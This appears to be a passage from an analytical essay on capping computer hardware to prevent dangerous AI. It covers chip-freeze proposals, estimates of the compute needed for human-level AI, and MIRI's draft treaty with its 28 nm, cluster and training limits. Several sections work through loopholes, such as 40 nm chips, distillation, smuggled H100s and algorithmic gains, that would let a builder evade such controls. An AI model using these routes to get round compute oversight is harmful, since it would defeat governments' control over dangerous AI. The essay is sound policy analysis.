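Branwen also argued, using the example of nuclear weapons, that governments can suppress the most advanced technology more easily than decades-old versions of it. Only a handful of countries have nuclear weapons, and newcomers' bombs have mostly been crude compared with the best American and Russian designs. By that reasoning, a return to 1990 would be among the hardest limits to enforce, because anyone breaking the limit would need only mid-1990s technology. Russia has already built a 0.35 µm lithography machine under sanctions.

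### Why a country might refuse

Readers who replied to the essay mostly doubted that the proposal was politically feasible. A country that stops improving its chips gives up economic and military strength, and any country that stays out gains an advantage. Smugglers would supply buyers in the countries that had signed an agreement. One reader compared the problem to cutting carbon emissions, where each country gains by leaving the cuts to others.

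The same reader thought nuclear weapons were a misleading precedent. The treaty against their spread let the five countries that already had them keep them, so the strongest powers had a strong incentive to enforce it. An agreement to halt chip progress would most heavily restrict the countries that lead in chips. Branwen replied that a defector would find it much harder than a country building its first bomb, since it would have to keep advancing the state of the art without foreign suppliers. That is a good answer if the limit is at the leading edge, but if the limit is far below it, a defector only has to keep using factories it already has.

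Branwen thought China was very unlikely to join, because its government depends on economic growth, distrusts international agreements and could claim the right to develop as the West did. In 2012 this was a concern for the future, since all the leading-edge factories were in the United States and allied countries, and the architect of China's Loongson processor did not expect to catch up with Intel until 2031. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has since produced 7 nm chips, so any worldwide limit that prohibits them would need China's consent.

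Another reader argued that high prices would not kill the chip industry, because wealthy customers would pay ten times as much for a chip. Branwen disagreed because the most expensive Intel processor he could find in a shop cost about $1,000. The reader turned out to be right, at least about AI, since companies buy H100s in large numbers at around $30,000 each. A tax or shortage that only raised chip prices would therefore do little to keep chips from AI developers.

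Berglas's proposal would do more harm to everyone else. Branwen acknowledged that a limit would raise the price of computing, with the worst effects on cheap devices and poorer countries, and that slower economic growth leads to deaths. Readers added that better computers help design drugs and save energy.

### Burns's limit on transistor density

More recently, Burns (2024), in *Putting Speed Limits on Silicon Chips*, called for a limit on how densely manufacturers may pack transistors, mainly for energy reasons. In his view, the industry pursued density for its own sake, which created a heat problem that required fans, heat pipes, special pastes and liquid cooling, and it now wants new power stations as well. He would replace the pursuit of density with "computational sufficiency", which means deciding how much computing society needs and supplying no more. He gave no figure for the limit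 and expected one to emerge from attempts at regulation.

The efficiency evidence Burns cites counts against his proposal. The number of computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009 and every 2.29 years from 2008 to 2023, a gain of about 90 times over those last 15 years. Greater density brought these gains, as Burns accepts, because smaller transistors take less energy to switch. He is wrong to call the link a coincidence. Better design also contributed, as Dally's breakdown for Nvidia chips shows, but a limit on density would still make each operation use more electricity.

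At 90 nm, transistors were packed more tightly in graphics processors than in ordinary ones, although Burns also writes that graphics processors had an advantage because theirs were less tightly packed. Nvidia's GeForce 8800 GTX had 681 million transistors on 484 mm², about 25 percent more per square millimetre than the Pentium 4. It stayed cool enough because its clock was slower.

A density limit would save energy only if people did much less computing as a result. Office users might, but AI developers probably would not, because electricity is a small part of what an AI chip costs them. They would more likely buy more chips and use more power. Limiting the power that data centres draw would be a more direct way to limit their energy use.

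### How much hardware human-level AI needs

Berglas had to guess how much computing power a human-level AI would need. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, estimated this much more thoroughly, consulting more than 30 experts. His preferred method counts signals in the brain. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each passes on a signal 0.1 to 1 times per second, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 floating-point operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

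Another method estimates the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, which is better understood than most of the brain. An old estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec gives 10^12 to 10^15 operations per second for the whole brain, while newer models of the retina give 10^16 to 10^20. Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is a less than 10 percent chance that it takes more than 10^21. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s.

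These are estimates of how much computing power would be enough, but a regulator needs to know the least that might be enough. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks less would be needed. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gives a 75 percent chance that one gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, which performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, could run an AI as capable and as fast as a brilliant scientist. He argues that copying the brain nerve cell by nerve cell is wasteful. A laptop could multiply two numbers by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator, but multiplying them directly takes far less work.

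Readers disputed this in replies to *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*. One argued that the brain's connections are too sparse for a graphics card, which is fast only at multiplying full tables of numbers. The same reader argued that memory bandwidth alone would require about 100 cards. Another estimated that 17 H100s could do the arithmetic but that the connections would fill 68 terabytes of memory, so the machine might need 960 A100s and cost $50 million. Byrnes replied that an AI need not store its knowledge in the same bulky form as the brain.

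The lowest estimates come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Byrnes quotes him as saying that a superintelligence could probably write a human-level program for an 80286, and that human programmers might eventually manage it on a home computer from 1995. Byrnes doubts the first claim because just reading every pixel from a camera would take more operations than the chip can do, and because the chip cannot address more than 16 megabytes of memory, which seems too little to hold what a person knows. But if Yudkowsky is right about the 1995 computer, no cap that leaves people with useful computers is certain to be low enough.

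Cogliati (2025) accepts a similar conclusion. In *Use computers as powerful as in 1985 or AI controls humans*, he calculates that 64 kilobytes of total storage is definitely too little for a dangerous AI, and that 2 megabytes is very likely too little as well. He says he would give up his own computer for one with 512 kilobytes and an 8 MHz processor if that removed the danger. Berglas's limit of one megabyte falls between Cogliati's two figures. However, both authors set limits for one computer, and a million computers with 2 megabytes each have 2 terabytes in total.

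Cogliati also suggests that a badly placed cap could make things worse. In *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, he argues that an AI that avoids harming others probably needs more hardware than one that does not, because it has more to work out. A cap between the two amounts would allow only the harmful kind. One reader answered that an AI has almost no chance of being ethical if its builders don't know how to make it so, and that the gap therefore hardly matters.

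On these estimates, a government would also have to collect existing hardware very thoroughly. About 130,000 RTX 4090s had been sold by early 2023, according to Byrnes. If officials found 99 percent of them, the remaining 1,300 could together still do 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's main range.

### Ten billion desktops or 600,000 chips

Reaching 10^15 FLOP/s would take ten billion 1990 desktops at 100,000 FLOP/s each. That is more than one for every person alive, and about 400 years of sales at the 1990 rate. At 100 W each, they would use nearly a third of the world's electricity.

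Connecting these computers would be less of a problem than it sounds, at least for work that can wait, because slow processors are easy to keep supplied with data. A megabyte holds three tables of 400 by 400 16-bit numbers. Multiplying two of them takes 128 million operations, or 21 minutes on such a machine, while fetching the two tables over a 10-megabit office network of the time takes half a second.

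Quick answers are much harder to produce. Suppose a model has a trillion weights in 100 layers, and each machine holds a 10 by 10 block of a layer's weights. A machine processes its block in 2 milliseconds, but every result in a layer is a sum of pieces from 10,000 machines. Distributing the inputs takes about 14 rounds of messages, and adding the pieces in pairs takes about another 14. At 1 millisecond per message, the 100 layers take about three seconds for each word. If the machines were spread across a continent and each message took 20 milliseconds, a word would take about a minute. The network could work on many texts at once, but it would produce each one too slowly for a conversation.

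A builder free to design new chips would not use desktops. The CNAPS chip of the early 1990s, with 0.8 µm features, did 3.2 billion operations per second on short integers. Redesigned for 1 µm, it would have 64 percent as many processors and run at 80 percent of the clock rate, so it would do about 1.6 billion operations per second.

| Computing power needed | 1990 desktops | Neural-network chips at 1 µm | H100s |
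|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s (low end of Carlsmith's main range) | 100 million | 6,000 | 0.01 |
| 10^14 FLOP/s (about one RTX 4090) | 1 billion | 61,000 | 0.1 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s (Carlsmith's central estimate) | 10 billion | 610,000 | 1 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s (high end of Carlsmith's main range) | 1 trillion | 61 million | 100 |

If half the dies worked, 610,000 chips would take about 45,000 wafers of 200 mm, just over two months' output from a factory that starts 20,000 a month. The chips would have about 100 gigabytes of memory in total, slightly more than an H100. A machine built from them would have 66 times as many processors as ASCI Red and would probably fail every few hours, but a government could build it. Berglas's 10 MHz limit would only double the number of chips needed. As at 0.35 µm, the law would also have to restrict chip designs or how many chips can be connected.

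Such a cap would help most by slowing training. At a third of its peak speed, the machine would need about 95 years for a training run of 10^24 FLOP, though it could run a model that someone had trained before the ban. This protection might not last, because learning may need less computation than that. By Carlsmith's central estimate, a human brain does about 10^24 FLOP in its first 30 years, but by his low estimate it does only 10^22, which the machine could do in about a year. Byrnes notes that the ratio of training computation to running computation is about ten million times higher for today's language models than for brains. *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, a page supporting the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also predicts that AI will stop needing enormous computing power, and calls for a ban on research as well as limits on chips.

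A regulator could choose a coarser feature size instead. While Dennard's rule holds, the operations per second from one die are inversely proportional to the cube of the feature size, so going from 1 to 10 µm would raise the number of chips needed for 10^15 FLOP/s from 610,000 to 610 million. But uncertainty about the brain makes the right limit hard to find. To force a builder to use at least 610,000 chips, the limit would have to be 4.6 µm if 10^13 FLOP/s is enough for human-level AI, but could be as fine as 0.22 µm if it takes 10^17. A feature size of 4.6 µm is close to that of the processors in late-1970s home computers, while 0.22 µm is finer than that of the Pentium Pro.

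## The draft treaty that draws its line at 28 nanometres

In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published two drafts of an international agreement to stop the development of artificial superintelligence. MIRI uses this term to mean an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, and it expects that building one with present methods would lead to that destruction. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanied the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published in November, revised the first draft and added plans for finding the world's AI chips.

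Both drafts define an "advanced computer chip" as one made at the 28 nm node or finer. Their other main limits concern computing power:

| Limit | What the November draft requires |
|---|---|
| Chips made at 28 nm or finer | Members need approval to sell them to non-members |
| Cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | The owner keeps it in a declared, monitored facility |
| Training run above 10^22 FLOP | The developer needs approval, and inspectors monitor the run |
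| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |

The United States and China would lead the agreement and would each have a veto.

### What the 28 nm definition does

AI chips are a subset of advanced computer chips in both drafts. The category covers chips designed mainly for AI and other hardware that people can effectively repurpose for it. Article VI, on chip production, treats AI chips much more strictly than other advanced chips:

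| | AI chips | Other chips at 28 nm or finer |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Monitored from fabrication to assembly, or halted | Not monitored |
| Sales between members | Tracked and normally approved | Unrestricted |
| Sales to non-members | Normally refused | Only with approval and tracking |
| Sales of manufacturing equipment between members | Only if the United States and China both agree | Unrestricted |

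The 28 nm line therefore mainly determines which ordinary chips a member may sell without approval to a country outside the agreement. A member would need approval to sell a phone processor, but not a 40 nm chip for a washing machine.

The definition also matters if a country leaves the treaty. A departing member must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or permanently disable its large AI clusters and assets such as advanced chip-making equipment. Read literally, this would require the United States or China to hand over or disable every production line at 28 nm or finer, including those that make chips for cars.

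Equipment is a weak point in Article VI. The draft defines AI chip manufacturing equipment as equipment used to make AI chips. If this definition depends on what the buyer plans to make, the rule has the same loophole as the American export rules. The draft leaves the exact list of equipment to an annex that nobody has written yet.

### The limits on clusters and training

The cluster limit is based on speed. Sixteen H100s have a combined TPP of 253,440 and cost about $500,000 in 2025. A well-funded university laboratory has a cluster of about that size, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). According to the earlier draft, 16 is twice the number described in the book as clearly safe.

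Scher and colleagues chose the 16-H100 threshold to fit the treaty's training limits. Running 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under that size could therefore do small training runs, but a banned run would be impractically slow.

Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if links faster than 25 gigabits per second connect them, or if they work together over a network. The draft is less clear about whether older chips count. It defines a covered cluster as "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the limit, and a 40 nm chip does not legally count as an AI chip because it is not an advanced chip. But the draft describes a networked cluster as made of "chips" of any kind and gives every supercomputer as an example. On the most natural reading,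 a large cluster of 40 nm chips is covered. The training limits apply regardless of the hardware used.

A machine built from 40 nm chips for a banned training run would still be illegal in a member country, but nobody would have monitored the factory that made the chips or tracked their sale.

### Why 28 nm?

The notes to the definitions explain the use of H100-equivalents but give no reason for choosing 28 nm. One advantage over the American limit of 16/14 nm is that it covers the hypothetical 28 nm copy of an H100, in which 8 to 20 chips would replace one H100. The 28 nm limit also just covers Google's first Tensor Processing Unit. That chip performs 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 736, so 344 of them would fit under the cluster limit, although the chip was not suited to training.

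No sharp technical break separates 40 nm from 28 nm. Both generations use flat transistors, and TSMC used immersion lithography for both. The US CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises chip factories, classes 28 nm logic as a legacy technology. The name "28 nm" still roughly matches the dimensions. TSMC's 28 nm process has gates about 117 nm apart and wires about 90 nm apart, and ASML's formula converts these spacings to a standard node of 27 nm. The drafts could define the limit with such a formula, but they use only the node's name.

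### Matching an H100 at 40 nm

Nvidia's GTX 580, a graphics card for gamers from 2010, has a 40 nm chip and so falls outside the definition. Two of these cards trained AlexNet, the network whose win in a 2012 image-recognition contest persuaded many researchers to switch to neural networks. Training took five to six days. If the cards ran at a third of their peak speed, it used about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, or one twenty-thousandth of the draft's monitoring threshold. AlexNet shows that 40 nm chips can train useful networks, but it was tiny by current standards.

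A GTX 580 performs 1.58 trillion 32-bit FLOP/s and draws 244 W. It has no faster 16-bit mode, so matching an H100's 990 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s would take about 630 cards (990 / 1.58). They would draw about 150 kW, compared with the H100's 0.7 kW.

The draft defines an H100-equivalent in two ways, which give different results for the GTX 580. By FLOP/s, about 10,000 of the cards reach the cluster limit. By TPP, only about 5,000 do, because the card works on 32-bit numbers. The draft does not state which definition applies when they differ.

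A 40 nm chip designed for AI would do far better. The GTX 580 has 3 billion transistors on 520 mm², a seventeenth of the H100's density. If a chip had that density but matched the H100's die size and the share of its transistors used for 16-bit arithmetic, it would perform 58 trillion FLOP/s at the H100's clock rate. At the 700 MHz of Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, which is more realistic for 40 nm, it would perform 23 trillion.

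Scaling up Google's chip gives a similar answer. Going from 28 to 40 nm halves the number of multipliers per square millimetre, but a die the size of an H100's has about 2.5 times the area of Google's. The resulting chip would perform about 110 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 28 trillion 16-bit operations, because a 16-bit multiplier is about four times as large. At 25 trillion, which is between this estimate and the earlier one, 40 chips would match an H100.

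The chips' electricity use is less certain. Earlier estimates suggest that a 28 nm substitute would use 2.5 to 12 times as much electricity as an H100, and going back one more generation multiplies that by about 1.4. The 40 chips would then draw between 2.5 and 12 kW together.

| Hardware | Chips to match one H100 | Power to match one H100 | Chips for 10^24 FLOP in a year | Power for 10^24 FLOP in a year |
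|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 580 (40 nm) | 630 | 150 kW | 60,000 | 15 MW |
| Hypothetical 40 nm AI chip | 40 | 2.5 to 12 kW | 4,000 | 0.25 to 1.2 MW |
| H100 | 1 | 0.7 kW | 100 | 0.07 MW |

The last two columns assume that training runs at a third of the hardware's peak speed, and the power figures exclude cooling and networking. Four thousand chips is less than half the number of processors in ASCI Red. Making them would take about 140 wafers at 29 good dies per wafer, and a factory that starts 20,000 wafers a month starts that many in a few hours. A government with a 40 nm factory could therefore make enough chips for a banned training run without breaking any of the draft's rules on chip production. It would still have to design the chip and its software, which could take a few years.

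Older chips make a secret cluster easier to find because they use more power. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 7 MW for the chips alone. The GTX 580s would draw 15 MW, which is above that level. The purpose-built chips would draw only as much as 350 to 1,700 H100s, so finding them would probably require an informant or an inspection.

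### How better algorithms weaken a hardware limit

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate, based on models from 2012 to 2023, that the training computation needed falls threefold each year. They conclude that at that rate, verification without draconian measures could last only a few years, because ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough to train a dangerous AI. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold on its own.

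More recent estimates are mostly higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) plotted the least computation anyone had used to reach each level of ability, using models from 2023 to 2025. The median rate of decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average that relied on the author's judgement gave 60-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. At the low end, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of about three- to fourfold, including one from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

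The rates matter a great deal for the cluster limit. The next table shows how long 16 H100s would take to train a model as capable as one that needs 10^24 FLOP when the agreement begins:

| Years after the start | Threefold a year | Tenfold a year | Sixtyfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 1 | 8 months | 10 weeks | 12 days |
| 2 | 12 weeks | 1 week | 5 hours |
| 3 | 4 weeks | 18 hours | 5 minutes |

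None of these rates is reliable. Epoch AI points out that researchers often have to guess how much computation a model took, and that developers tune models to score well on the tests that measure their ability. The sixtyfold rate is probably too high to last three years.

The gains may also be smaller for small training runs. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, a transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older kind of network at 10^15 FLOP, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If much of the measured progress comes from innovations that work best at large scale, someone with an illegal cluster would benefit less than the table suggests.

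Better training data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the progress, is more of a problem for the draft. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with about 3 percent of the training computation. The draft would let people keep using most existing models, which could supply training data for small new ones.

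Lowering the limits every year would work only for a while. If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold a year, keeping a banned level two years away would require lowering the cluster limit from 16 H100-equivalents to 0.6 after three years, which is less computing power than two RTX 4090 gaming cards have.

A feature-size limit would have to become coarser to keep pace. If a die's arithmetic speed falls with the square of the feature size, offsetting a threefold yearly gain means multiplying the limit by about 1.7 each year. The 28 nm limit would rise to 48 nm after one year and 84 nm after two. With a tenfold yearly gain, it would reach 280 nm after two years, close to the generation of the Pentium Pro. The government would also have to track all existing chips with feature sizes between the old and new limits.

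### Limits on research

Article VIII of MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research into methods that would greatly improve general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the computation it needs, and into training spread over many small clusters. It would allow narrow uses such as medical diagnosis. The earlier draft had a wider ban, covering any improvement to the methods for making leading models and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.

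Both versions also restrict research into better AI chips and better ways to make them. This restriction would do more to limit further shrinking than the 28 nm definition does, because it would stop chipmakers from developing processes for AI chips that are finer than the current leading edge. It would be hard to apply, however, because phone makers pay for much of the same development.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) supports the argument that AI would continue to improve through data and algorithms if governments limited only computing power. Limits on research are harder to enforce than limits on chips, which inspectors can count, because a new algorithm may exist only in a few people's heads. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and protecting whistleblowers. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical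 staff and that far fewer are essential.

That might be enough to stop large research programmes, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is much less likely to catch a few people working on an unusual approach with ordinary computers. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that controls on human researchers would lose much of their effect once AI systems could do the research. The draft's long-term success therefore depends most on its research restrictions, which are the hardest of its rules to verify.

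### Phones and gaming computers

In response to the objection that most modern electronics contain chips made at 28 nm or finer, MIRI says members could keep making and trading ordinary chips. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the book's website, argues that inspectors could tell phone chips from AI chips made in the same factories. AI chips currently stand out for their high-bandwidth memory and their tensor cores or similar units.

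The draft's definition of an AI chip works for an H100 but less well near the boundary. Its examples include NPUs, the small neural-network processors now built into most new phones. The NPU in Apple's A17 Pro phone chip does 35 trillion operations per second. If these are 8-bit operations, its TPP is 280, and about 900 phones in one warehouse would exceed the cluster limit. A gaming café with 48 RTX 4090s would also exceed it. Scher and colleagues admit that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, and they leave a more precise definition to an annex. Exempting unconnected consumer devices would solve the warehouse problem, but inspectors would have to check that nobody had connected them.

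### Chips already in use

Governments would also have to find the AI chips that people already own. Article V gives members 120 days to move every cluster above the limit into declared facilities. Scher and colleagues would start with the largest, using sales records, satellite images, electricity data and inspections. They compare how long a cluster needs for a banned training run with how soon they expect officials to have registered all clusters of that size:

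| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

On this schedule, officials would register most clusters before those clusters could finish a banned run. But the schedule conflicts with Article V, because registering the smallest covered clusters would take two years instead of 120 days. It also assumes that 16 H100s will still need two years to finish a banned run, which holds only if the limits on research are effective.

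Smuggled chips are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues put the number of H100s smuggled into China at between 100,000 and a million. Even 1,000 of these chips, 1 percent of the lower estimate, could complete a banned training run in 12 days if someone brought them together. China's authorities would have to find the smuggled chips and convince the United States that they had done so.

### Countries outside the agreement

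A country that refuses to sign could still try to build superintelligence. MIRI replies that the agreement can work without every country joining, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, factories and cloud computing can deter or detect such attempts. Non-members would find it hard to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If sanctions and other pressure failed, the draft would allow members to use cyberattacks or military force against the project.

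The restrictions on equipment are more useful here than the 28 nm definition. A non-member that already had a 40 nm factory could make the 4,000 chips in the earlier example. One that had to start with something like Russia's 0.35 µm machine would need about 2.5 million chips. Keeping immersion machines and the parts to maintain them away from non-members would therefore make a banned run much harder, though not impossible.

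Military threats might deter a small country but would be very dangerous to carry out against a nuclear power. The draft acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. In a later version published in July, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) still judged that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that advances in AI could make it less effective.

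### Other proposals in 2026

The 28 nm line seems to be a minor part of MIRI's plan. MIRI's May 2026 summary leaves it out and describes the hardware limits in H100-equivalents. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, proposes a similar system of training limits and monitored data centres. He considers it much easier to track new chips, which very few factories make, than to find old ones, and wants governments to start soon. He also says the agreement has to prevent dangerous models from being trained, because a model that takes 10,000 to 100,000 graphics processors to train may need only a few to run, and limits on large clusters would then no longer contain it.

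*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines how inspectors could track AI accelerators under any such agreement, whatever its threshold. It leaves ordinary processors and consumer graphics cards, including the GTX 580 and the much faster RTX 4090, for later research, so the problem of people combining consumer hardware remains open.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries. If the supply of computing power keeps growing during the pause, a country that cheats can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, leaving its rival less time to respond. In Gan's example, the two countries have enough reason to cooperate for 18.9 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months. The exact figures depend on the example's assumptions, but they support a less prominent part of MIRI's Article VI, which would let the United States and China cap the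 number of AI chips made each year. A cap limits the growth in computing power directly, whereas a fixed feature size lets factories keep adding chips.

In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). Its central ban depends on an AI system's traits, not on the feature size of the chips that run it. Better algorithms would not make such a ban outdated, but officials would need ways to test for the traits and to find computers where someone might be developing them in secret.
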